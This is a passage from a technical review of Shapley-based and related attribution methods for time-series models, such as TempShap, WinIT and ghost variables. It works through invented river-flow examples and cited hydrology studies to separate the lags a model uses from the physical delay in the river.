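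### Time Consistent SHAP

Time Consistent SHAP, which Villani and colleagues propose, starts with whole variables as players and then divides each variable's credit over time. It first calculates an attribution for each variable with its whole history masked or revealed. It then fixes the oldest time step at its actual values and recalculates the attributions for what remains, then fixes the next step, and so on. The credit for variable $i$ at step $t$ is the resulting change:

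$$\beta(t,i) = \phi(t,i) - \phi(t+1,i)$$

where $\phi(t,i)$ is the attribution to the variable when all steps before $t$ are already known. With $N$ variables and $W$ steps, there are $W \times 2^N$ groups to evaluate instead of $2^{WN}$. For four variables and ten steps, that is 160 instead of about 1.1 trillion.

In the invented model with rain at lags 0 to 3, rain's total attribution for 12 March, two days after the storm, was +8. Fixing the oldest value, at lag 3, leaves +8.5 for the others. Also fixing lag 2 leaves −2.5, then fixing lag 1 leaves −0.5, and fixing lag 0 leaves nothing. The successive changes of −0.5, +11, −2 and −0.5 equal the ordinary Shapley values for the four lags, as they do for any linear model.

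When lags interact, the fixed order can move credit from one lag to another. Suppose a model predicts extra flow only after two wet days in a row, and its baseline is dry weather. Ordinary Shapley values divide the extra flow equally between the two days. Time Consistent SHAP gives all of it to the second day, because adding the first day's rain doesn't change the prediction while the second day is still set to dry. If either wet day alone were enough, the first day would get all the credit.

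Villani and colleagues interpret the value at the oldest step as the variable's overall importance and the value at the newest step as the forecast's sensitivity to the latest input. This interpretation fits $\phi$, not the changes $\beta$. A plot of $\phi$ for the river would show +8 at lag 3. An analyst could mistake this for the effect of rain three days ago, but that rain's own share is −0.5.

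Villani and colleagues find surges in importance using event detection, the totals by input date described earlier. They tested it on a recurrent network trained on one household's electricity use, with windows of ten steps. Surges in the totals generally coincided with activity on one of the submeters, which record use in different parts of the house. However, they calculated these totals from ordinary attributions to single cells, not from Time Consistent SHAP, and the data have no known lag.

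### How WinIT scores delayed effects

An input can matter to a prediction several steps later. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT to capture such delays. WinIT is not a Shapley method, because it compares only two removals instead of averaging over all orders. Let $i_{a..b}$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a learned generator replaces a variable's values from time $a$ to time $b$, using only data from before $a$. The importance of the value at time $a$ for that prediction is

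$$I(a,b) = i_{a..b} - i_{a+1..b}$$

The invented model uses only the rain of two days ago, and the only storm is 60 millimetres on 10 March. Replacing all rain from 10 March onwards with the average changes the forecast for 12 March by 22. Replacing it from 11 March onwards changes nothing, so 10 March scores 22 − 0 = 22. Replacing it from 9 March onwards also changes the forecast by 22, so 9 March scores 22 − 22 = 0. Each score belongs to one input date and one forecast date, so the two-day gap is visible. WinIT then averages the scores over a window of forecasts, and the result shows only the input date.

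The method can still credit a lag that the model does not use. The river model discussed earlier forecasts flow from yesterday's flow alone, and successive days have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the flow was average until it rose to 3 standard deviations above average two days ago, then fell to 2.4 yesterday. Given the 3, an ideal generator produces replacements for yesterday's flow that average 2.4, so replacing yesterday alone leaves the average forecast unchanged. Replacing both days lowers it from 2.4 to 0. The unused lag 2 therefore gets the whole 2.4, as it did when the earlier lag always came first in the Shapley calculation. A learned generator may behave differently. In the three small models discussed earlier, WinIT gave lag 2 no credit.

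### TempShap step by step

TempShap makes every cell a separate player. For each forecast, Zhao and colleagues calculate the attributions as follows:

1. Replace every cell with its variable's mean in the training data, run the model, and record the squared error of the forecast.
2. Restore the actual values one cell at a time in a random order, and run the model after each.
3. Credit each cell with the fall in squared error that follows when its value returns.
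4. Mask everything again and restore the cells in the reverse order.
5. Average the two credits for each cell, then repeat with more pairs of orders and average the results.

For 336 cells, one order requires 337 runs of the model. The main timing results use 32 pairs of orders.

Suppose an invented linear model forecasts a flow of 15 when rain is average, and uses coefficients of 0.4 for lag 1 and 0.2 for lag 2. For 11 March, the day after the storm, restoring lag 1 raises the forecast by 22 and restoring the dry lag 2 lowers it by 1. The errors depend on what the river then does:

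| Cells restored (invented data) | Forecast (m³/s) | Squared error if the flow was 40 | Squared error if the flow was 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 625 | 0 |
| Lag 1 only | 37 | 9 | 484 |
| Lag 2 only | 14 | 676 | 1 |
| Both | 36 | 16 | 441 |

If the flow was 40, restoring lag 1 reduces the squared error by 616 when it is restored first and by 660 when it is restored second, so its credit is the average, 638. Lag 2's credit is −29. If the flow stayed at 15, the same forecast was a false alarm, and the credits are −462 for lag 1 and +21 for lag 2. Ordinary attributions to the forecast would be +22 and −1 in both cases.

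TempShap therefore needs the observed outcome. It can explain why the forecast for yesterday was accurate or inaccurate, but not a forecast for tomorrow. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version that divides up the forecast instead of its squared error. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, the average position of the most important variable's credit differed between the two versions by no more than 0.3 time steps, so the choice had little effect on timing in those cases.

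### Tests with planted lags

To test such a method, researchers simulate data from a formula with a known lag, train a model on the data, and check whether the explanation points to that lag. Success shows that the model learned the lag and that the method recovered it from the model. It does not show that the method can find a delay in a measured system, where the input table may omit the right lag or a gauge's day may start at 09:00. Failure is harder to interpret, because an accurate explanation would also score low if the model had never learned to use the lag.

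Zhao and colleagues trained a recurrent network on simulated data with eight variables and windows of 24 steps. One variable affected the outcome only at positions 8 to 11, and another only at positions 16 to 19, so the true centres were 9.5 and 17.5. TempShap's estimates, which are average positions weighted by the size of the attributions, were 9.7 and 17.0. If positions are counted from the oldest step, as in the paper's results on real data, the true centres lie 14.5 and 6.5 steps before the first forecast.

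Zhao and colleagues drew new input values independently at each time step, so the inputs were not autocorrelated and only the planted positions held information about the outcome. Some variables were correlated, but only within the same step. The test therefore leaves out the overlap between neighbouring lags that makes lags hard to separate in real data.

Both estimates are also slightly too close to 11.5, the middle of the window. Small attributions to irrelevant positions would have this effect, because the method averages absolute values, which cannot cancel. An even spread of 8% to 10% of the total attribution over the window would account for both errors. This effect matters more on real data, where Zhao and colleagues report centres between 11.4 and 14.3 and describe most of the profiles as nearly uniform. A uniform profile has a centre of 11.5, so a centre of 12 does not mean that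 the model relies on a position near 12.

A similar test with narrower ranges, centred on 9 and 17, compared several methods. TempShap estimated the centres at 9.4 and 16.4. PAX-TS, which changes small parts of the input and does not use Shapley values, gave 9.4 and 15.2. A method that groups variables and time segments gave 13.0 and 11.5, putting them in the wrong order. WindowSHAP produced no centre for either variable, because its players in this comparison combined all variables within a block of time.

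Leung and colleagues planted a fixed delay instead. Their data consist of three series with occasional random spikes. In one version, the label the model must predict changes from 0 to 1 when the first series spikes. In the other, it changes two steps later. A perfect explanation would give the highest score to the spike that causes the change. The table reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking:

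| Method | No delay | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| GradSHAP | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.187 | 0.005 |

FIT measures an input's effect only on the prediction at the same time step, before the delayed label changes. The same limitation probably explains the results for the two occlusion methods, which replace an input and record how the prediction responds. WinIT's performance improved as its window grew to three steps, enough to cover the spike and the two steps after it, and then levelled off. The test is good evidence that WinIT can find when an isolated input with a delayed effect occurred, but it is a favourable case because the spikes occur at random and neighbouring values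 contain little information about them. The scores also measure how well a method finds the spike, not whether it gives the length of the delay.

Autocorrelation plays a larger part in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, July 2026), which explains models that predict a series from its own past. The autorelevance function replaces one lag at a time with an estimated value and measures the change in the forecasts or in their squared errors. The partial autorelevance function uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in mean squared error among the lags, and scales the shares to add up to 1. In the main results, the values for absent lags are the forecasting model's own one-step-ahead predictions.

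In their simplest test, they simulated 1,000 points from the series

$$y_t = 0.4\,y_{t-1} - 0.5\,y_{t-3} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. They trained on the first 800 points and calculated the scores on the last 200. Lags 1 and 3 received the largest scores, both with an automatically selected linear model and with a recurrent neural network. With the linear model, the autorelevance of lag 2 was close to zero, as it should be.

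This series is only moderately autocorrelated. Its coefficients imply a correlation of 0.42 between successive values and −0.04 between values two steps apart, so the values at lags 1 and 3 are almost uncorrelated. River flow or groundwater level can have a day-to-day correlation well above 0.8, which would make it much harder to find the right lag. Each of the paper's simulated examples is also a single series, so the results do not show how often the method would pick the wrong lag.

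A second simulation added effects of past random noise at lags 1 to 3. Lags 1 and 3 again ranked highest, but the linear model also gave lag 2 a small score. This score is expected because rewriting the formula to use only past values of the series gives lag 2 a coefficient of 0.28, compared with 0.60 for lag 1 and −0.70 for lag 3. The method also recovered lags 1, 12 and 13 from a neural network trained on a nonlinear series in which the sign of the value 12 steps earlier determined the coefficients.

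Cardenas and colleagues then used 144 months of airline passenger numbers, transformed to remove the trend and the yearly cycle. Lags 1, 12 and 13 stood out with a standard seasonal model, and lag 9 also stood out with a neural network. Lags 1, 12 and 13 are expected because the seasonal model fits the series well, not because of a measured delay in passenger behavior. They also warn that a model with poor forecasts can produce misleading scores, since it supplies the replacement values.

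Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, compared methods on a series in which each value is 0.6 times the value three steps earlier, plus 0.25 times the value 12 steps earlier, plus noise. The model was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each connection between its units. None of the methods uses Shapley values. Mysore's own method traces the effect of each input through those curves, and the others use the sensitivity of the whole model:

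| Method | Average area under the precision–recall curve | True lags in the top 5 | True lags in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore's method | 0.44 | 50% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 50% | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.53 | 50% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 0.07 | 17% | 17% |

Mysore's method scored 0.75 in its best run and placed both lags in the top five. The averages better indicate what an analyst should expect from a single trained model. On average, every method except the random ranking placed one of the two lags in its top five out of 96 positions.

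The scoring may be too strict, however. The network forecasts 16 steps at once, but the test counts as correct only the inputs 3 and 12 steps before the first forecast. For the second forecast, the same lags fall one position later. Mysore's method adds up effects on all 16 forecasts, so its score can drop when it credits inputs that the network correctly uses for later forecasts.

The series also has an unusual autocorrelation pattern, in which values three steps apart have a correlation of 0.73 but adjacent values are uncorrelated. This is because both lags are multiples of three, so the data are three interleaved series that do not affect one another. A method is therefore more likely to misplace credit at lags 6 and 9 than at lags 2 and 4. But in daily flow, adjacent lags are the hardest to tell apart.

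### Redundant inputs

None of these tests plants a lag in a series where neighbouring values are nearly the same. The closest evidence comes from a separate simulation, in which Zhao and colleagues made two noisy copies of the signal that drives the outcome and added six irrelevant variables. They measured how much accuracy the model loses without both copies, and then how much of that joint value each method credits to the pair:

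| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Removing one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

At the lowest correlation, the results varied too much between runs to distinguish the two methods. At the highest correlation, removing one cell at a time misses about half of the pair's value. Zhao and colleagues explain that when one copy is removed, the other makes up for it.

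A river example shows how squared error produces this result. Suppose a model gives the flows of one and two days ago a weight of 0.5 each. Both flows were 10 above average, and the model correctly forecast a flow 10 above average. Masking both lags raises the squared error from 0 to 100, but masking either one alone raises it only to 25, so removing them one at a time credits them with a total of 50. In TempShap, restoring the first lag reduces the error by 75 and restoring the second reduces it by 25. Each lag gets the average of the two, 50, for a total of 100. If the model used only yesterday's flow, both methods would give it all the credit.

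Even when the attributions to the two copies add up to the pair's full value, they do not show which copy carries the physical signal, because the split depends on the weights the model happened to learn. The attributions also depend on the choice of players. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with whole variables as players, the pair received about 347% of its joint value, and the split between the copies varied from run to run. The attributions to all eight variables still added up to the correct total, but that total does not determine how much any pair receives.

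Zhao and colleagues also tested on real data whether TempShap ranks inputs usefully. They replaced cells with their means in ranked order and measured how quickly the forecasts worsened. TempShap's ranking did better than removing one cell at a time in 26 of 27 runs, and better than PAX-TS in 24. When they instead replaced the cells with values predicted from the remaining ones, TempShap did better than removing one cell at a time in only 11 runs, and better than PAX-TS in only 3. With these predicted values, ranking cells by their average absolute attribution gave the best median score.

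They do not explain this reversal. One likely cause is that TempShap masks cells with means, so the original test matched its assumptions. When the series is autocorrelated, filling a deleted cell from its neighbours restores much of the lost information. A ranking that doesn't account for this can place cells early in the deletion order even though the remaining data can replace their values.

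## Checks on how the model uses a lag

Researchers who plant a lag in simulated data know the correct lag, but an analyst with a trained model of a real river does not. The analyst can still change an input, remove a column or retrain the model as often as necessary, and record what happens to the forecasts and their attributions.

### Two dates for every attribution

The simplest check is to store each attribution with its forecast date, its input date and the value measured that day. For the invented storm, the entry would be an attribution of +22, a forecast date of 11 March, an input date of 10 March and a measured value of 60 millimetres. A rolling total needs two input dates, the first and last days of its window.

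The analyst then looks up the input date in the rainfall record. If there was a storm that day, the storm and the column's lag together explain the date of the spike. If the rain was ordinary, such as 41 millimetres between days with 38 and 39, the spike must come from a threshold in the model or an interaction with another input. The analyst cannot detect an error in the record's clock from the labels, so it helps to note the hour when the gauge's day begins.

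The labels also make clear why one tempting test fails. Suppose an analyst moves the whole rainfall series one day later and runs the same trained model on it, to see whether the spike "follows the rain". The 60 millimetres now carry the date 11 March and enter the lag 1 column in the row for 12 March. For the linear model, the new attribution is

$$\phi_1'(t) = \beta_1\,(x_{t-2} - \bar{x}) = \phi_1(t-1),$$

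which is the old curve moved by one day. The same happens with any model whose only inputs are rain columns, as long as the background data stay the same. Nothing in the calculation refers to the river, so the spike would move by a day whether the water took an hour or a week to arrive.

The test can still catch programming errors. If the spike moves by anything other than one day, the code that builds the table probably has a mistake, or the model has other inputs, such as the month, that did not move with the rain. If the model were retrained on the moved series with lag 0 available, the coefficient of 0.4 would shift from lag 1 to lag 0, and the main spike would return to 11 March. The lag the model learns therefore depends on how the two records are aligned, including any errors in their dates.

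### A one-day pulse

A pulse test compares two runs of the trained model that differ in one day's rain:

1. Choose a stretch of ordinary weather that begins early enough to fill every lag column before the pulse. A recurrent network needs a longer run-up, because it carries information forward from earlier steps.
2. Run the model and save its forecasts.
3. Add the pulse to one day of the rainfall series and rebuild the table of inputs, so that every column containing that day changes, including rolling totals.
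4. Run the model again and subtract the first set of forecasts from the second.

If past flow is among the inputs, the analyst also has to decide whether, after the pulse, that column should keep the original flows in both runs or use each predicted flow as the next day's input. The table shows the effect of adding 60 millimetres of rain on 10 March. The first model uses rain at lags 0 to 3, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The second model adds 0.5 times yesterday's flow to 0.4 times yesterday's rain.

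| Forecast date (invented data) | Rain lags only (m³/s) | With past flow, original flows kept (m³/s) | With past flow, predictions fed back (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 March | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 March | +24 | +24 | +24 |
| 12 March | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| 13 March | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| 14 March | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Keeping the original flows isolates the model's use of yesterday's rain, because nothing else changes. But it also gives the model a contradictory history, in which 60 millimetres fell and the river did not rise. Feeding the predictions back removes the contradiction and gives the model's full impulse response, but it also lets small errors build up. If training had produced a coefficient of 0.6 for past flow instead of 0.5, the response on 11 March would still be +24, but the total over all days would be 60 instead of 48.

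One pulse is enough to check a linear model. Other models need pulses of several sizes, added on both wet and dry days. For example, the tree with a split at 40 millimetres would not respond to a pulse of 20 millimetres on a dry day, although it uses yesterday's rain. In the formula for the June storm, the same pulse raises the prediction more when the river is already high. A model that reacts only to two wet days in a row would have to be tested with pulses on two successive days.

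A pulse test can show which lags a model uses, how strongly and for how long, but not whether the river responds in the same way. If a model learned from rainfall records dated a day late, it would respond to the pulse at the wrong lag. The test would measure that lag accurately but would not reveal the error.

### Pulse tests on rainfall–runoff networks

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes pulse tests among its 37 tests of whether hydrological models obey physical laws. Many of these tests compare two runs that differ in one respect, because a model that ignores an input can look sensible in any single run. The models tested include a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, from the line of models behind a global flood-forecasting system.

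Adding a storm did not change the LSTM's output before the day the storm fell, and 32% of the added rain appeared as runoff. In another test, however, after a pulse of 120 millimetres, runoff later fell 0.18 millimetres a day below its level in the run without the storm. Li and colleagues could score 28 models on this test, and 8 failed, including some without neural networks. It is therefore worth checking pulse tests for a negative response at some lags, which a plot of the peak alone would miss.

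The LSTM also responded weakly to extreme rain. When Li and colleagues scaled the largest storm to ten times its size, the LSTM turned only 35 of the 526 added millimetres, about 7%, into runoff. A simple reference model, which conserves water exactly, turned between 56% and 100% of the added rain into runoff. An analyst who tested the LSTM with one enormous pulse would underestimate its response to ordinary storms.

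A pulse test on a daily model must also use daily rows, because the LSTM treats each row as a day. Given the same month of weather as hourly and as daily rows, the LSTM produced runoff volumes that differed by 73.8% of the rainfall. The lags the test finds are counted in rows.

A larger study, *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026), examines the shape and timing of such responses in real catchments. It covers 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well, and extracts the LSTM's responses to isolated impulses in precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water the air could take up if the ground held enough). The responses could vary with the lag, the size of the impulse and the date.

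In more than 70% of rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature was associated with higher simulated flow and a faster response, even without rainfall. This is hard to justify physically, because warm air usually increases evaporation and these catchments have little snow to melt. In snow-dominated catchments, the network often used potential evapotranspiration as a proxy for the causes of snowmelt. Bayati and colleagues suggest several explanations, including seasonal patterns that link temperature and flow, training on a mixture of flow regimes, and missing inputs.

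A SHAP plot for one of these networks could therefore show a jump in the attribution to temperature one day after a warm day. The jump would correctly describe the network, but it would be a mistake to read it as the river's delay after warm weather, because the warmth probably did not raise the river. High accuracy does not rule this out, since the study included only catchments where the network was accurate. However, the study's test is whether each response fits accepted mechanisms of streamflow, which is better suited to finding a response of the wrong sign than a delay that is a day too long.

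### Marginal and conditional values side by side

Another check is to calculate both marginal and conditional Shapley values for the same model, dates and columns. If a lag receives credit only in the conditional values, the credit comes from correlation between the inputs, as it did for the flow from two days earlier, which the model did not use.

The comparison should cover many dates. The marginal attribution to yesterday's rain is also zero whenever yesterday's rain was 5 millimetres, because 5 millimetres is the average, even though the model uses the column. A zero across the whole record is much stronger evidence that the model ignores a lag.

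Software can undermine the check, because path-based TreeSHAP would hide the difference the analyst is looking for and fitted regressions can create a false one. When both versions give a lag credit, the comparison can't show how much of the conditional credit comes from the model's own use of that lag.

### Retraining with other lags

The checks so far examine a finished model. Retraining tests whether the lag it relies on most depends on which columns the modeller supplied. The analyst trains a model with rain at lags 0 to 7, trains it again without lag 1, and compares the accuracy and attributions of the two models on dates that neither used in training. Lag 0 belongs in the comparison even if a forecaster would not have it in time. If most of the credit moves to lag 0 when that column is included, lag 1 may have ranked first in the original model only because it was the most recent value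 available.

When a column is missing, its neighbours take over part of its effect. Yachouti, Perrin and Garnier, in *Towards History-aware Sensitivity Analysis For Time Series*, derive the amount for a linear system in which only the current value is available. If successive values have a correlation of $\rho$, and each value depends on earlier ones only through the one before, the current value receives the coefficient

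$$\beta_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{K} \beta_s\,\rho^s$$

where $\beta_s$ is the true coefficient of lag $s$ and $K$ is the longest lag. For the invented coefficients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 raises the coefficient of same-day rain from 0.1 to 0.24. A correlation of 0.95 raises it to 0.75, almost the sum of all four. A model that sees only today's value of a slowly changing variable can thus seem to show an immediate response to something that acts over several days.

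Removing lag 1 alone has a similar effect on both sides of the gap. Under the same assumptions, the best linear estimate of the missing value gives each neighbour a weight of $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, or 0.28 when the correlation is 0.3. Lags 0 and 2 therefore each gain 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11. For the storm of 10 March, the attributions change as follows:

| Column (invented data) | Forecast date of the spike | Trained with lag 1 (m³/s) | Trained without lag 1 (m³/s) |
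|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, lag 0 | 10 March | +5.5 | +11.6 |
| Rain, lag 1 | 11 March | +22 | (no column) |
| Rain, lag 2 | 12 March | +11 | +17.1 |
| Rain, lag 3 | 13 March | +5.5 | +5.5 |

The largest spike moves from 11 to 12 March, although the river and its records are the same. The loss of accuracy measures how much information in lag 1 the other columns could not replace. If adjacent lags have a correlation of 0.3, the neighbours of lag 1 recover only about 17% of its variance, and forecasts get noticeably worse. At a correlation of 0.98 they recover 98%, so accuracy would barely change even if the original model relied almost entirely on lag 1.

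A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the original model ignored the column. A large loss is good evidence that the column contains information that the other columns lack, though this may be about the weather or the gauge's clock rather than the water's travel time.

*Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* compares models trained on the calendar alone, on weather alone and on both. Two of the calendar-only networks detected 7 of the 8 disease-risk events in the test year, and a simple monthly average detected 6. Adding weather helped some types of model and not others. Yet in a model with both kinds of input, the SHAP analysis attributed predictions to weather as well as season. The attributions described what that model used, but only retraining without weather showed how little it may have needed the weather data. Eight events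 are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that the calendar alone can account for much of their performance.

The vineyard results also depended on how many past days the models received. This may partly be because a longer history leaves fewer usable dates after the start of the record or after a gap. Training and testing both models on the same forecast dates removes this effect.

### Ghost variables

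Retraining replaces the model that the analyst wanted to understand. Delicado and Peña (2019), in *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, keep the model and replace one column instead. The replacement, called a ghost variable, is a prediction of that column from all the others. To test lag 1, the analyst fits a second model that predicts yesterday's rain from the remaining columns, puts its predictions in place of the actual values, and runs the original model on test data. The relevance of lag 1 is the average squared change in the forecast:

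$$\text{Rel}(Z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i, z_i) - f(x_i, \hat{z}_i)\bigr]^2$$

where $z_i$ is the actual value of the tested column in row $i$, $\hat{z}_i$ is its ghost and $x_i$ holds the other columns.

On 11 March, no rain fell on either side of the storm, so the ghost for the 60 millimetres is about 2.2 millimetres. Replacing the 60 millimetres with this ghost lowers the forecast by 0.4 × 57.8 = 23.1 cubic metres per second. This drop is close in size to the attribution of +22, which compares the storm with the average of 5 millimetres.

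Over a whole record, the two can differ greatly. Delicado and Peña compare the ghost method with retraining without the column and with the common practice of shuffling its values at random. In a linear model, retraining and ghosts give the same relevance in principle, the squared coefficient times the variance that the other columns cannot predict. Shuffling gives twice the squared coefficient times the full variance. If the daily values in the invented example have a standard deviation of 10 and lag 1 has a coefficient of 0.4, the results are:

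| Correlation between successive days (invented data) | Retraining without lag 1 | Ghost for lag 1 | Shuffling lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 32 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 32 |

The effect of shuffling a lag reflects its coefficient, but shuffling pairs each value with unrelated neighbours. The ghost method instead replaces the value with one predicted from its neighbours, so a lag's relevance shrinks when its neighbours predict it well. For the model that uses only yesterday's flow, suppose the flow fell from 3 standard deviations above average the day before to 2.4 yesterday, exactly as its correlation of 0.8 predicts. The ghost for yesterday's flow is also 2.4, so the forecast does not change, even though the model uses no other input.

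A change in the forecast is direct evidence that the model uses the lag, because only that input changed. The unused flow of two days ago would always score zero, but conditional Shapley values give it credit. A score near zero can mean either that the model ignores the lag or that other columns predict it well. For example, if the table also includes a derived column such as a three-day total, subtracting the other two days from it gives yesterday's rain exactly. The ghost then equals the real value, and the score is zero even if the model uses yesterday's rain. To avoid this, the analyst should leave the total out when predicting the ghost, then recalculate it from the replaced value.

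### Seeds and background samples

A single result may depend on chance in training or in the explanation. To separate the two, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, first retrained the model with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. They then kept one trained model and used different seeds to draw new background samples. They used five seeds for each step and backgrounds of 100 rows, a common size in the SHAP library's examples.

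Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows, while new background samples caused more on the larger ones, which had about 45,000. Forty years of daily river data have about 14,600 rows, which falls between these sizes, so an analyst should test both. The datasets cover income, credit and diabetes rather than time series, and correlated lags could make retraining matter more.

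If daily rain has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and the background is 100 independently drawn days, the background average varies by about 1 millimetre from sample to sample. In a linear model with a coefficient of 0.4, the attribution of +22 and all the others then shift together by about 0.4. In a model with interactions, the shift can be uneven.

Hwang and colleagues also found that summarising the data by cluster centres made results more similar across repeated runs, but these results could differ sharply from those calculated with the full training data. An analyst should therefore choose the population first, such as all days or only winter days, and then vary only the sample drawn from it.

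A column's lag fixes the date of its spike, so agreement between runs on that date gives little evidence about how the model uses the lag. It is more useful to compare which column has the largest attribution to the storm in each run.

That column may well change when the model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that when correlated inputs can swap rank between equally good models, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every input. Retraining can reverse the order of two interchangeable inputs half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

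The type of model also affects how credit is divided between correlated lags. In an idealised account of boosted trees, the input that the first tree happens to choose receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of an equally useful neighbour, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. For a correlation of 0.98, that is about 25 times. A correction based on experiments makes the ratio smaller, and in random forests the credit evens out as trees are added. A sharp peak at one lag in a single XGBoost model is therefore weak evidence that the neighbouring lags contain less information.

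Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models. They give a formula for the number of models needed to rank two inputs, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the inputs' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If lag 1 scores 1 higher than lag 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 11 models. If the differences are normally distributed, the averaged scores then have a 5% chance of ranking the lags in the wrong order.

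But the average describes the group of models, and the one in use may rely on lag 2. A forecaster can avoid this mismatch by using the average of the models' forecasts. If every explanation uses the same background data, the combined forecast's attributions for a date are exactly the average of the models' signed attributions.

Retraining with new seeds does not expose every source of instability. Bardossy and Loritz (2026), in *Assessing robustness and uncertainty in rainfall–runoff modelling using LSTM ensembles*, trained the same LSTM architecture 100 times on British and American catchments. In many catchments, accuracy varied strongly between runs, so an analyst should compare attributions only between models of similar accuracy. The spread between runs still understated the full uncertainty. All the runs use the same training years, with the same storms and clock errors. Training on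 different years as well can show whether a few events determine the preferred lag.

### Inputs the model never met

Pulses, masks and shuffled columns, like marginal Shapley values, can give the model inputs unlike any in its training data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw because the model's output for such inputs is unreliable.

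The objection is stronger for some variables than for others. One wet day among dry ones is common in a rainfall record, and an analyst can choose a pulse no larger than the storms in the training data. A one-day jump in groundwater level may have no precedent. Changing one variable alone can also break its links with other variables. If a temperature impulse leaves potential evapotranspiration unchanged, the network receives a warm day on which the air's demand for water did not rise.

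This may explain part of the odd response to temperature that Bayati and colleagues found. When Li and colleagues warmed the air by 3 °C and raised evaporative demand along with it, their LSTM did predict less runoff, but in three of five runs the drop was too small to pass. These two results cannot settle the question, because the networks differed and one warming was brief and the other sustained. Repeating the temperature impulses with a matching rise in evapotranspiration would settle it.

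Li and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their tests, which mostly use an invented catchment with generated weather. If the model responds strangely there, it may be breaking a physical law, or the inputs may be far from its training data. Either way, the response is a problem for a forecaster who might face such a storm. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to infer which lag the model uses on ordinary days.

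Analysts can also make artificial inputs more realistic. *TIMING* (2025), a method based on integrated gradients, masks whole segments of a series instead of scattered points, to preserve the dependence between neighbouring values. But longer segments make it harder to separate lag 1 from lag 2. Ghost variables keep a replaced value consistent with its neighbours without merging lags. Analysts can also build longer artificial series. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) gave a trained LSTM a smooth yearly temperature cycle and constant precipitation from mid-October to mid-March, to see how winter precipitation affected the simulated flow during spring snowmelt. Such a series suits delays of months, for which the effect of a one-day pulse might be too small to notice.

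In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, Kirchner (2026) uses recorded rain instead of artificial inputs. He statistically estimates how the model's simulated flow and the observed flow each respond to an impulse of rain, then compares the two responses. The estimates come from ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis, which Kirchner (2024) introduced in *Characterizing nonlinear, nonstationary, and heterogeneous hydrologic behavior using ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis (ERRA)*. Unlike the classical unit hydrograph, which assumes that runoff is proportional to effective rain, these responses can change with rain intensity and ground wetness.

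Both estimates use the same recorded weather, so the model is never run on a day that could not occur. If the estimates differ, that is good evidence that the model has learned the wrong response. Agreement is harder to interpret, because wrong dates in the rainfall record would shift both responses equally.

The method can also mislead if the model receives recorded past flow. Suppose a model ignores rain and forecasts that today's flow will equal yesterday's. If the invented river responds to rain at lags 0 to 3, the forecasts will show the same response at lags 1 to 4, with a clear peak two days after the rain. Adding a pulse to the rainfall while keeping the recorded flows would not change that model's forecasts.

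## Checks on the physical delay

An analyst has to estimate the river's own delay from the rain and flow records or by experiment, not from the trained model. Methods that use the records depend on the dates being correct. If the rain of 10 March is listed under 11 March, each of these methods will give a delay that is a day too short, and comparing their results will not reveal the mistake.

### Cross-correlation

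The simplest method shifts one record against the other and calculates the correlation at each shift. For rain $x_t$ and flow $y_t$ on $N$ days, the cross-correlation at a shift of $k$ days is

$$r_k = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N-k}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_{t+k}-\bar{y})}{s_x\,s_y}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means and $s_x$ and $s_y$ the standard deviations. The same definition serves astronomers who time changes in the light of active galaxies, as in *On the Reliability of Cross Correlation Function Lag Determinations*. For pairs of climate records, *Influence of autocorrelation on the topology of the climate network* (2014) takes the delay to be the shift with the highest peak.

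If each day's rain were independent of the day before, the cross-correlation would have the same shape as the river's response. Let $h_l$ be the extra flow $l$ days after one extra millimetre of rain, and let $\rho_j$ be the correlation between rainfall values $j$ days apart. Then

$$r_k \propto \sum_l h_l\,\rho_{|k-l|}$$

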